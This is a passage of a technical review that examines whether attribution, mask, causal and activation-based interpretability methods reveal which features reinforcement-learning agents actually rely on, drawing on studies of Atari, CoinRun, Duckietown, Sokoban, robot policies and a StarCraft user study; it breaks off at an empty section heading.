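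The program then uses the learned graph to build a causal mask. In each state, it ranks the active alarms by how likely they are to be root causes, keeps the top K and sets the probability of every other action to zero. Agents with this mask earned higher rewards and cleared the alarms in fewer steps than the same algorithms without it.

This graph affects the policy's choices, unlike a graph used only for explanation. Suppose alarm A is off, and alarm B is on and has triggered alarm C. With K set to 1, the mask allows only the action that treats B, so the graph and the list of active alarms fully explain the choice. With K set to 2, the mask allows treating B or C, and the neural network chooses between them using the full state. If the agent treats B, the mask explains why it didn't treat A but not why it chose B over C.

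Cai and colleagues' own theory allows two agents with the same correct graph to make opposite choices. They prove an upper limit on the total variation distance between two masked policies, which runs from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies that share no actions. The limit is half the sum of the number of entries that differ between the masks and the number of actions both masks allow. If two policies have identical masks that allow two actions, the limit is ½(0 + 2) = 1, which doesn't restrict the distance.

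### CartPole and LunarLander

Da Costa Cunha and colleagues also offer ExplainableSCM, a method for explaining trained agents, which they tested on CartPole and LunarLander. They say it can identify "which state features truly matter for decisions". They trained a neural network f alongside the policy to predict the next state s′ from the current state and action. They define the importance of state variable sᵢ as the average size of the slope ∂s′/∂sᵢ, which measures how much the predicted next state changes when sᵢ changes slightly.

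The policy doesn't appear in this formula. It affects the result only through the states the average covers and the data used to train f. The pole's angle gets a high score if it has a large effect on the next state, even if the policy's actions don't depend on it.

In CartPole, the method ranked the pole's angle first, which the researchers describe as consistent with physics. The simulator's standard equations give the same ranking without any agent. With the pole upright and at rest, the absolute slopes of the four next-state variables with respect to each current variable add up to about 1.33 for the pole's angle, 1.02 for each of the two velocities and 1.00 for the cart's position. The angle comes first because a tilted pole falls faster. The ranking would therefore also be consistent with a policy that always pushed left.

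In LunarLander, horizontal position ranked first, which da Costa Cunha and colleagues explain by the need to line up with the landing site. That explains why a good pilot would need the variable, so it concerns task relevance. But the network f predicts movement and doesn't receive the reward, so it has no information about where the agent should land. While the spacecraft is in the air, moving it sideways shifts its next horizontal position by the same amount and has little other effect. The ranking's agreement with domain knowledge is therefore weak evidence that the method measured even task relevance correctly.

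The paper also compares the method with random attributions. Across similar states, the method's importance scores varied 96 per cent less than random ones in CartPole and 68 per cent less in LunarLander. The random baseline probably consists of fresh random numbers for each state, because its reported variances, 0.076 and 0.074, are close to the variance of about 0.083 for numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The paper describes the baseline as giving every variable uniform importance, but scores that were always equal would have no variance. Almost any systematic method would be more stable than random numbers, including one that picked the same wrong variable in every state.

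The study also reports correlations of 0.9997 and 0.994 between predicted and actual next states, which support using f to estimate what another action would have led to. To find out what the policy uses, the researchers could instead have calculated the slopes of the policy's action probabilities. CartPole's policy has only four inputs, so they could also have checked the result by changing the pole's angle in the input, holding the other three values fixed, and recording whether the agent still pushed the cart the same way.

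## Can these methods show that an agent relies on the wrong feature?

To show that an agent relies on the wrong feature, we have to show that its policy depends on the feature and that the feature will stop being a good guide somewhere the agent will operate. Studying the policy alone can't establish the second point, because it depends on the task. If a mask keeps a row of buildings, for example, an engineer can recognize the problem only by knowing that other towns have different buildings. Researchers call this fault causal confusion, in which the policy learns a cue that accompanies the right action in training and fails when the cue no longer accompanies that action.

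### The light on the dashboard

The idea comes from imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. In the main example from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same image with the dashboard hidden. Both networks fit the recordings well, but only the one without the dashboard drives well. The network that sees the dashboard has learned to brake when the light is on. When it drives by itself, nobody has pressed the brake, so the light stays off and the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian.

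More information therefore made the driving worse. To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the state in two control tasks and three Atari games, where it appeared as a small number on the screen. Policies with this cue needed many more demonstrations to match policies without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the policy with the cue predicted the expert's actions better on recordings outside its training data but earned less reward when it played, so predicting recorded actions well doesn't rule out causal confusion.

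### One policy for every subset of features

If the state has n features, 2ⁿ different subsets of them could be the causes of the expert's actions. De Haan and colleagues train a single network to cover all of these subsets. For each training example, they draw a random list G of n zeros and ones, multiply each feature by the matching entry, and give the network the result and G. With G, the network can distinguish a hidden feature from one whose value happens to be zero, whereas SSINet's frozen policy can't distinguish a masked pixel from one that is actually black. After training, fixing G produces a policy that uses only the features whose entry in G is one.

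As with the lamp and the siren, the recordings can't show which subset is right. One way to choose is to find the states where policies for different subsets disagree most, ask the expert what to do there, and see which subsets' policies match the answers. The other is to let the policies act and compare their returns. Trying every subset would take too long, so the program gives each feature a weight and predicts a subset's score by adding up the weights of its features. The table uses invented returns to show how this could work for the car.

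| Features available to the policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 10 |
| Dashboard light | 0 |
| Both | 2 |

If all four policies drive equally often, the average return is 6 with the pedestrian visible and 0 without, so the pedestrian's weight is 6. The average is 1 with the light visible and 5 without it, so the light's weight is −4. The program keeps the pedestrian and drops the light.

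In both control tasks, comparing returns led to the correct features within tens of episodes. For the Atari games, a separate network first condensed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. The chosen policies matched ones trained without the misleading cue in two games and improved in the third, but asking the expert didn't work in any of them. The method also needs features that are already separate. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the three variables of one control task together, the return fell from −137 to −145 when they compared returns, and from −140 to −165 when they asked the expert.

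Selecting features by return finds the task-relevant ones, meaning those that help a policy do well. It also produces a new policy instead of diagnosing an existing one. This is useful for building a better self-driving car, but not for deciding whether to trust an existing one.

Later work on imitation has also mostly tried to prevent the fault. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that de Haan and colleagues themselves added the misleading cue to simplified environments, and focuses on policies that copy the previous action. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) chooses which features to hide by changing the state in which an episode starts, without asking the expert or using rewards. *GABRIL* (2025) guides the network during training with recordings of where people look,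 which works only if they look at the right things.

### ReCCoVER

*ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) adapts the training on subsets to reinforcement learning and uses it to check a finished policy before deployment. It first selects critical states, in which the agent's estimate of future reward is higher than in any state it could reach next. These usually come just before a reward, such as when a taxi is about to drop off its passenger.

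A second network then learns a policy for each subset of features. It hides a randomly drawn subset in each episode and learns by trial and error from rewards instead of from an expert.

Next, ReCCoVER takes each critical state and sets one feature to a different value, which breaks that feature's usual link with the others. It keeps only changes that lead to states the agent has rarely met, which in the published settings means states that occur at most once in the recorded play. The suspect policy and the subset policies each act for a few steps from the altered state. If the suspect policy does badly and some subset policy does much better, ReCCoVER reports causal confusion and recommends that policy's subset of features. If they all do badly, the altered task may be impossible.

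Gajcin and Dusparic tested this on two small grid worlds. In the first, a taxi's state includes a description of the passenger that normally goes with a particular destination. In the second, a car waits at a traffic light behind another car that normally obeys the light. To produce policies that relied on the wrong feature, they scrambled the destination or the light's colour during training, so the agent had to use the passenger description or the car ahead.

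| | Taxi | Traffic light |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading cue | Passenger's description | Movement of the car ahead |
| Subsets trained, out of all possible | 4 of 32 | 3 of 64 |
| Critical states | 16 | 2 |
| Altered environments per critical state | 8.81 | 14 |
| States with reported confusion | 4 | 1 |

The four taxi states were the drop-offs at the four destinations. In the traffic state, the car ahead ran a red light and the confused agent followed it. The researchers then worked out by hand where each policy went wrong and trained new ones to use the recommended features there. ReCCoVER reported no confusion in either new policy, although it found only one critical state to check for the traffic policy.

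The main weakness is that the subset policies are trained separately from the policy being tested and have their own weights. When a subset policy succeeds, it shows that the altered task can be solved with those features, but not which features the tested policy used. If a weak policy that relied on no misleading cue failed in a state it had rarely seen, and a subset policy happened to succeed there, ReCCoVER would still report causal confusion.

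The evidence that an agent relies on the wrong feature comes from its own behaviour in the altered states. For the taxi, the direct test is to change only the passenger's description and see whether the taxi heads somewhere else. ReCCoVER can create that state, but every reported failure came from changing the destination. A taxi that relies on the description should also have failed when the description changed, and Gajcin and Dusparic don't explain why no such failure appeared.

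The choice of critical states is another limitation. The researchers motivate it with the danger of a self-driving car reacting wrongly in a near-collision, but a near-collision is unlikely to be a peak in expected reward, so the method could skip it. They describe the work as exploratory. The results show that the procedure can detect a fault they planted, similar to the hint pixels planted in Atari, if they also include a suitable subset among the few they train.

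### Pong and CoinRun

A fairer test would use agents that picked up a wrong cue without anyone intending it. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) reports one in Pong. Its agents turn the screen into a list of objects, calculate relations such as the distance between two objects, and choose an action with a decision tree that people can read. The tree for Pong mostly compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height and the ball's height have a correlation of 0.996.

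The researchers then made the opponent invisible but kept it playing. Their own agents fell to the level of random play, and so did ordinary deep networks trained on the normal game. When the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents, those agents could play both versions. Delfosse and colleagues call the fault previously unknown, but *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested it, after agents did better against an opponent that always tracked the ball than against one that tracked it only part of the time.

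Importance maps of the deep networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the failure casts doubt on the faithfulness of such maps. But the maps marked the opponent's paddle, and hiding that paddle ruined the agents' play. The mistake was at least partly in the interpretation, since a reader would assume that the agent watches the paddle to aim past it. Testing whether the maps were also wrong about the ball would require moving the ball while the opponent stayed still.

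The other well-known case is CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough for agents to find it anywhere.

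An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so a trained agent's success rate has to be compared with the rate of getting the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

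Langosco and colleagues also made gradient maps of the critic, which highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin. But across 950 images, the coin's presence made no discernible difference to the critic's average estimate. Someone who saw the coin highlighted could easily have concluded that the agent was pursuing it.

Anyone who concluded from the critic's map that the wall was the agent's goal would also have been wrong. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned to keep moving right. No group of pixels corresponds to "right", so a mask couldn't outline this cue. At best, the mask would leave out the coin, which an engineer would notice only by checking whether the coin was included.

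Two further experiments by Langosco and colleagues, in mazes, would also be useful for scoring discovery methods.

| Training | Test | Behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese placed at random | Goes to the corner |
| Goal is a yellow diagonal line | Choice of a yellow gem or a red line | Usually goes to the gem |

The second agent chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, which suggests that it had learned the colour rather than the shape. A mask that correctly covered the yellow line in the training maze would not have shown which of these properties the agent relied on. Pixel masks show where a feature is, but the fault here is in which property of the feature the agent uses. A method that works with named properties, such as Delfosse and colleagues' trees, can at least represent that difference.

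Such tests now have many more candidates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) simplified Atari games. People coped with the changes, but agents' scores dropped sharply across several algorithms and network designs. The paper attributes the drop to shortcuts. A lower score alone doesn't identify the shortcut, because an unfamiliar screen may also lower an agent's score.

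There appears to be no published case of a learned mask such as SSINet's exposing a wrong cue that nobody had suspected. A readable tree led to the test in Pong, and in CoinRun the researchers predicted the fault from how they had arranged the levels.

### "Attention shift" in Duckietown

Shi and colleagues use SSINet's masks to explain a failure. Their car, trained on the *empty* map, drove much worse on some other maps, including *zigzag*, *zigzag-city* and *S-turn-city*. In one example, as the car approaches a left-hand corner surrounded by grass and a lake, the mask moves from the white edge line to the grass and water, and the car gets stuck. They call this attention shift and say the car fails because it "mistakenly attends to the background".

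The images show that the mask moved as the car failed, but not that the background caused the failure. The car may have steered badly for another reason, such as a bend sharper than any on its training road. Once it had turned the wrong way, its camera would show less of the line and more of the lake, which would move the mask. The mask could also be inaccurate. If the decoder was trained only on images of *empty*, it had no examples of lakes and may mark them wrongly whatever the policy does.

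The maps allow a partial check because they come in pairs with the same route and different scenery. The suburban maps have only grass and a few toy ducks, while the city maps add buildings, water and vehicles. Shi and colleagues name *S-turn-city* among the failures but not plain *S-turn*, which supports their explanation. But the car also did badly on plain *zigzag*, the hardest of the five routes, so it can fail without a busy background.

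The correlation between mask quality and return doesn't help show whether the agent relies on the wrong feature, although the paper presents it as showing how the agent's attention influences its performance. All the masks in that comparison were for the same frozen driving policy, so the result shows only that the policy drives better on some masked images than on others.

An engineer could test the explanation by saving the image just before the car goes wrong, replacing the lake with the plain background of *empty*, and running the policy on the edited image. If the steering recovers while the road lines are unchanged, the lake caused the error. Pasting the lake beside an easy bend on *empty* would test whether adding it makes the policy steer badly. Shi and colleagues report neither experiment, so attention shift is a plausible description of what accompanied the failure but has not been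 shown to be its cause.

### Following attention during training

Most studies examine an agent only after training. Beylier and colleagues also tracked each object's share of the agent's saliency during training. They used the same images throughout, so any change in these shares must come from changes in the network's weights.

In Breakout, all four algorithms began the same way. The shares of the ball and paddle rose, while those of the bricks and the score fell, before the agents' scores had noticeably improved. The bricks' share later rose again for DQN and QR-DQN. For DQN, this began early and coincided with a plateau, and its agents finished with about 200 points, while the others finished with about 400. The researchers attribute part of the difference to the replay buffer, a store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN learn from repeatedly.

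This is the closest any of these methods comes to an early warning. QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO, so the dependence on brick colour that the recolouring test revealed could not be detected from its score. An engineer could use the rising share to choose which object to alter and which saved version of the agent to test. But because it is a share, it can also rise when the ball's saliency falls. Beylier and colleagues say that these profiles can't establish whether the policy uses a feature, and pair them with tests of behaviour.

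One of those tests is inconclusive. The researchers trained a simulated human arm to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a screen. The agents gave more saliency to proprioception, the sense of the arm's own position, than to vision, and the researchers suspected that the agents had memorised where the buttons were. Agents trained with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres gave the buttons significantly more saliency but performed far worse, averaging −4.5 compared with the original agents' 76.4.

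That comparison shows that training on a different task produces different agents, but not that the original agents had memorised the button positions. The researchers could have tested for memorisation by moving the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones and checking whether the arm still reached for the old positions.

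## Do features learned from the network's internal activity give better evidence?

A mask shows which part of an image may have produced an action, but not how the network classified what was there. To find that out, researchers study activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and the action. They search the activations for recurring patterns, then change a pattern while the agent is running and record what the agent does. This intervenes on the policy's internal computation instead of its input.

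A network that processes images usually arranges each layer's activations into channels. A channel is a grid that roughly covers the image, with one number for each position. One channel might have high values wherever a lamp appears. But a network can represent one object across several channels, or several unrelated objects in one channel, so researchers look for combinations of channels too.

### Matrix factorization

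In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues looked for such combinations in an agent trained on CoinRun. The game's levels contain a coin, as well as buzzsaws and moving enemies that the agent has to avoid. They used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which needs no labels. NMF starts from a table with one row for each position in each sampled image and one column for each channel. It then approximates each row as a sum of a few shared patterns, using no negative numbers.

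Suppose three positions have the channel values (2, 4, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 3). Scaling two patterns, (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1), is enough to reproduce all three. Because the patterns and scaling factors can't be negative, the patterns can't cancel each other out, which makes them more likely to correspond to separate objects.

Hilton and colleagues found that NMF worked better on attributions than on activations. They used integrated gradients to calculate how much each activation contributed to the critic's estimate of future reward. A pattern that is common but hardly affects the estimate has small attributions, so it tends to drop out. NMF found the remaining patterns, and the researchers named each one, for example "coin" or "enemy moving left", after looking at the image patches where it was strongest.

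These features can explain errors that a mask can't. The critic's estimate of success once dropped from 94 to 85 per cent for a single step, too briefly to affect the agent's behaviour. It dropped because the agent's own figure, crouching in grey-blue against a mottled background, had activated the buzzsaw feature. A mask might have marked the figure, but it couldn't have shown that the network was treating it as a buzzsaw.

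### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

To test whether the agent uses a feature, Hilton and colleagues removed it from the network. If a is the list of channel values at one position and v is the feature's pattern, the edited network uses

a − v (v · a) / ‖v‖²

which is what remains of a after subtracting the part that lies along v. They built this subtraction into the next layer's weights, so it applied to every image. In practice each pattern consisted almost entirely of one channel, and the edit came close to switching that channel off. The table lists the percentage of 10,000 levels that each version failed, by the object that caused the failure.

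| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made fatal collisions with buzzsaws 34 times as common and left other failures almost unchanged, whereas general damage to the network would have increased them all. The researchers found the feature without labels, predicted a specific failure and then measured it in the agent's behaviour. This is stronger evidence that the policy depends on the feature than a high return on masked images, which many different masks can achieve. The test also avoids the weakness of explaining an agent through its critic. Although the critic's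 estimates helped to select the feature, the actor shares the edited layers, and the test counted the actor's failures.

The other edit was less precise. Collisions with enemies moving right became eight times as common, although the edit targeted enemies moving left. Hilton and colleagues point out that enemies can change direction, so the agent may have overlooked an enemy moving left and hit it after it turned. Another possibility is that the feature also helps the agent detect enemies moving right. Hilton and colleagues' claim that the edits had no measurable effect on the agent's other abilities depends on the first explanation.

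Neither edit blinded the agent to buzzsaws completely. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original network failed 32.20 per cent of levels because of them. Removing the feature produced only about 39 per cent of the increase in failures that invisibility did. Repeating the procedure raised this to about half before it damaged other abilities. The researchers conclude that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws. If those had been complete substitutes, as the lamp and the siren are under the either-signal rule, the edit would have changed nothing.

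The method's results also depend on how many levels the agent was trained on. Hilton and colleagues trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged how many of each network's features made sense. On average, they accepted 20 per cent of the features with 100 training levels and 84 per cent with 100,000. The judgements were subjective, and for one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher accepted 52.5 per cent of the features and the other 8.75 per cent. The networks trained on 100 levels completed fewer than two thirds of new levels, which suggests they had memorised much of what they learned. If the pattern holds elsewhere, features will be hardest to interpret in the agents most likely to rely on the wrong cue.

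### Sparse autoencoders

NMF describes a layer with a handful of patterns. A sparse autoencoder can learn more features than the layer has channels, on the assumption that only a few are active at once. Researchers first applied it widely to language models, as in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023).

The autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on recorded activations. Its encoder turns a list of activations x into feature strengths a₁, a₂, …, none of them negative. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, u₁, u₂, …, and adds up the results, along with a constant, to get a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

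‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …)

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalizes active features. Suppose a layer's activations are (3, 4), λ is 0.1 and the constant is zero. With a single feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8), the loss is lowest, at about 0.50, when the feature's strength is 4.95. With one feature for each activation, the lowest loss is about 0.70. Training therefore favours a single feature for the combination (3, 4) if it occurs often, perhaps because a lamp produces it.

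Like SSINet's loss, the autoencoder's loss combines an error with a penalty for keeping too much, but its error compares activations rather than the policy's actions. It can therefore learn a feature for anything the layer represents, whether or not the later layers use it. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tries to correct this for agents that play the Game of Hidden Rules, in which they sort pieces into buckets, by training an extra output to predict the agent's action scores from the same features. This favours features that predict the action, but a feature can predict the action without affecting it, just as the siren predicts what a car will do even if the car responds only to the lamp.

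Imperfect reconstruction can also distort the result of an edit. *RAVEL* (2024), a study of language models, notes that the encoding is reversible only if the reconstruction error is zero. If a researcher changes one feature and feeds the reconstructed activations back into the policy, the error alone may change the action. Running the policy on unedited reconstructions would measure that effect.

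### Features in robot policies

Researchers have recently trained autoencoders on the activations of vision-language-action (VLA) policies, large networks that control a robot using camera images and a written instruction. One of these policies, OpenVLA, learned from recorded demonstrations rather than rewards, but the same methods for studying activations apply to it.

Early results were mixed. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) report in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* that Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) found features that people could interpret and use to steer a robot, but most responded to only a few episodes or scenes. At most one in ten was general, and in OpenVLA fewer than one in 200. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the design of the autoencoder Swann and colleagues used, which averaged the activations for all the image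 patches, words and parts of the coming action into a single list. They encode each one separately instead. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) also introduces a way to sort robot policies' features into types, using measures such as the share of episodes in which each feature is active. People check a sample of the features, and a classifier trained on that sample sorts the rest.

MIND, a method from Ahmed and colleagues, trains its autoencoder without labels but names the features from a list that the researchers write in advance. The list includes states, such as "bowl grasped", and decisions, such as "gripper closing next". A feature gets a name only if both the named fact is true nearly every time the feature is active and the feature is active in a large enough share of the cases where the fact is true. The name must then meet the same standards on new episodes, which guards against names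 that fit only the examples a person happened to look at.

For decision features, they also hold the feature at a multiple of its highest recorded value while the robot runs. For 12 of 14 kinds of motion in OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named way from 0–0.25 to 0.92–1. Random features of the same strength didn't steer the arm, so the effect isn't just from disturbing the network.

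The experiment shows that a strong enough signal in one feature can move the arm, but not that the arm's movement depends on that feature in ordinary operation, when the signal is weaker and other features are active. To test that, the researchers would have to switch the feature off and see whether the arm still moved in the named way.

The state features bear more directly on what the policy saw, and MIND's explanations depend on them. If the gripper closes short of a bowl, MIND can attribute the failure to a premature decision rather than a misjudged position, because the "gripper closing next" feature is active and the "gripper near bowl" feature is not. But the method applies the clamping test only to decisions. The policy may represent the bowl's position somewhere else, in which case an inactive "gripper near bowl" feature is weak evidence about what went wrong. The named features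 do help detect failures. For the policy π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues found that these features separated failing from successful runs about as well as the full activations did, with half the false alarms.

Removing features isn't always informative either. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Pong agents kept their scores when one layer was reduced to its active neurons, and played at random when those neurons were removed. The paper calls the active neurons necessary and sufficient, but both results were almost inevitable because it also describes the layer's other neurons as inert. Neither result shows what any of the neurons represents.

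### Probes in Sokoban agents

Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a chosen concept from the network's activations. Probes are supervised, so researchers can't use them to discover features they haven't thought of.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. A program could work out these labels from the agent's later moves, but the researchers had chosen which concepts to test for.

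To change the agent's plan, the researchers added a probe's weights for the desired direction to the activations at a square. They also added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the agent's usual route. They tested this on 200 levels where the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random weights of similar size.

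| Layer edited | Long walk: probe | Long walk: random | Long push: probe | Long push: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probes clearly did better than chance, but the random edits also succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route can divert the agent. Without this control, 56.2 per cent would have looked like stronger evidence than it is. The random results varied widely between the five sets of weights, so the control figures are rough.

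On ordinary difficult levels, editing is harder. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used a more exact edit. If h is the list of activations and p the probe's weights, they replaced h with

h + p · max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

which is the smallest change that raises the probe's output to at least α. They then counted how often the agent's behaviour changed as intended. The table compares this with how well each probe predicts its concept, measured by an F1 score out of 100.

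| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that changed the behaviour as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

A probe can therefore predict the next box fairly well even though changing its output hardly affects the agent. The agent may never use this information, or the edits may have failed to change it properly. The researchers edited only the current square of the box, target or agent, so the activations elsewhere still contained the old plan. When they used a larger α, the agent could start to act randomly because the edit had pushed the network into an unusual state. Blacked-out images cause a similar problem. An edit that works shows that the activations it changed can influence behaviour, but the agent may still use the information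 when an edit fails.

In most cases, the agent also recovered from a successful edit, forming and following a better plan once the researchers stopped imposing a poor one.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then studied the same network without probes. They inspected its 96 channels by hand and found 59 that held the planned paths of the boxes or the agent. For example, a "box right" channel has high values on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. They found no pattern in 21 channels.

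To test the classification, they erased each chosen channel's memory of the previous step and let the network recompute its values from the current image. This keeps the activations closer to normal than holding them at zero. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also tried a random 37 of the path channels, which lowered the share by 41.3 per cent. The difference is therefore mostly due to what the channels contain, not how many were erased.

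Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation", because the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The evidence for this is stronger for agent movements than for box movements. Editing the agent-movement channels changed the action in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 20.7 per cent for the earlier probe. For box movements the figures were 86.3 and 82.5 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. The comparison may also mix easier and harder levels. The probe figures match those from the 2024 study, which used the hard set, while the later paper normally used levels of medium difficulty.

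### Swapping activations in a maze

Researchers can make an edit less artificial by copying activations from another run of the same network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) did this with one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which had been trained with the cheese always near the upper right corner. The researchers inspected the 128 channels in a middle layer, without an algorithm or labels, and found 11 with high values at the cheese's position.

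They then ran the agent in one maze but replaced the values of these 11 channels with those from another maze. In 200 mazes, they checked the agent's most likely action at the point where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The action changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The 11 per cent measures the effect of anything else the channels carry and any disturbance from mixing two mazes. The difference is good evidence that the agent uses the position of the cheese.

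The researchers could redirect the agent by raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, although the agent sometimes ignored the edit. They scored each edit by how likely the agent was to head straight for the chosen square, adjusted for distance. In small mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of tracking it that they hadn't found.

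The direction of an edit also mattered. Mini and colleagues recorded how the layer's activations changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this change made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A researcher who tried only addition could have concluded that the agent didn't use these activations.

### Checking what a feature represents

Even a successful edit does not establish what the feature represents. Hilton and colleagues named one feature after the coin, but it also responded to a white square in the top left of the image when the agent was running right at full speed. The game displays the agent's speed there. If researchers removed this feature and the agent failed more often, they might conclude that it could no longer detect the coin, when it had actually lost information about its speed. Some other feature names, such as "buzzsaw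 obstacle or platform", show the same uncertainty.

A feature's name can also be entirely wrong. Suppose the braking car responds only to the siren and has an internal feature that is active whenever it brakes. An engineer looks at the images where the feature is strongest, sees a red lamp in every one and names the feature "red lamp". Testing the name on held-out episodes doesn't reveal the error, because the lamp and siren always come on together. Switching the feature off stops the car from braking, which seems to confirm that the car brakes for the lamp.

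The edit correctly shows that the car uses the feature, but the engineer also has to find out what activates it. Showing the network a red lamp without the siren would leave the feature inactive and expose the mistake. To trace an action back to the input, researchers therefore need to test how changing the input affects the feature, as well as how changing the feature affects the action.

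## Do the discovered features help people understand the agent?

An explanation can identify a feature the agent uses and still leave people with a wrong idea of the agent, or it can help people even though it misstates why the agent acts as it does. Researchers use "interpretable" for both faithful explanations and ones that people can use.

Shi and colleagues, who introduced SSINet, write that an explanation should make sense to people without a background in machine learning and should accurately represent the reasons for the agent's decisions. Their loss has a term for each aim. One term penalizes the pixels that the mask keeps, because they say a smaller mask is easier for people to understand. The two aims can conflict. For the car that brakes for either a lamp or a siren, a mask that shows only one signal is simpler to read but leaves out half of the rule.

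The paper claims easy understanding "even for non-experts" but reports no study with participants. Its evidence is example masks, the agent's returns and actions on masked images, and the masks' overlap with lane lines that the researchers marked by hand. None of this measures whether people understand the agent better after seeing a mask. Other researchers have run studies with participants on causal explanations and saliency maps.

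### Predicting a StarCraft agent

Madumal and colleagues tested their action influence models, which combine a hand-drawn causal graph with learned equations, on 120 people recruited online. Participants watched five 15-second clips of an agent playing StarCraft II. Those who received explanations could ask why the agent took an action or why it didn't take another. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action after each. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0, so always answering "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16.

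| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal chain | 10.90 |
| Causal chain with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| A variable that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Participants scored significantly higher with the simpler causal chains than with no explanation or a single named variable, but not with the detailed version. They seldom answered "I don't know", and giving that answer no points hardly changed the averages. Scored this way, the averages correspond to about 5.5 correct predictions out of eight with causal chains and 4.2 without explanations.

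People also rated the causal chains as more complete, more sufficient in detail and more satisfying than the single-variable explanations. Their ratings of their own understanding and their trust in the agent did not differ significantly. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may take more interaction to develop, or that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player.

This is good evidence that the explanations are useful, but little evidence of whether they are faithful, because the program builds them from a model of the game and takes only the chosen action from the policy. Someone who learns that depots and barracks lead to a larger army can predict what a sensible player will do, and the accuracy of the equations suggests that this agent mostly behaved like one.

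To test faithfulness as well, researchers would have to ask participants about situations where a wrong explanation leads to a wrong prediction. For example, they could ask what the braking car will do when the lamp is red and the siren is silent.

### Saliency maps in games

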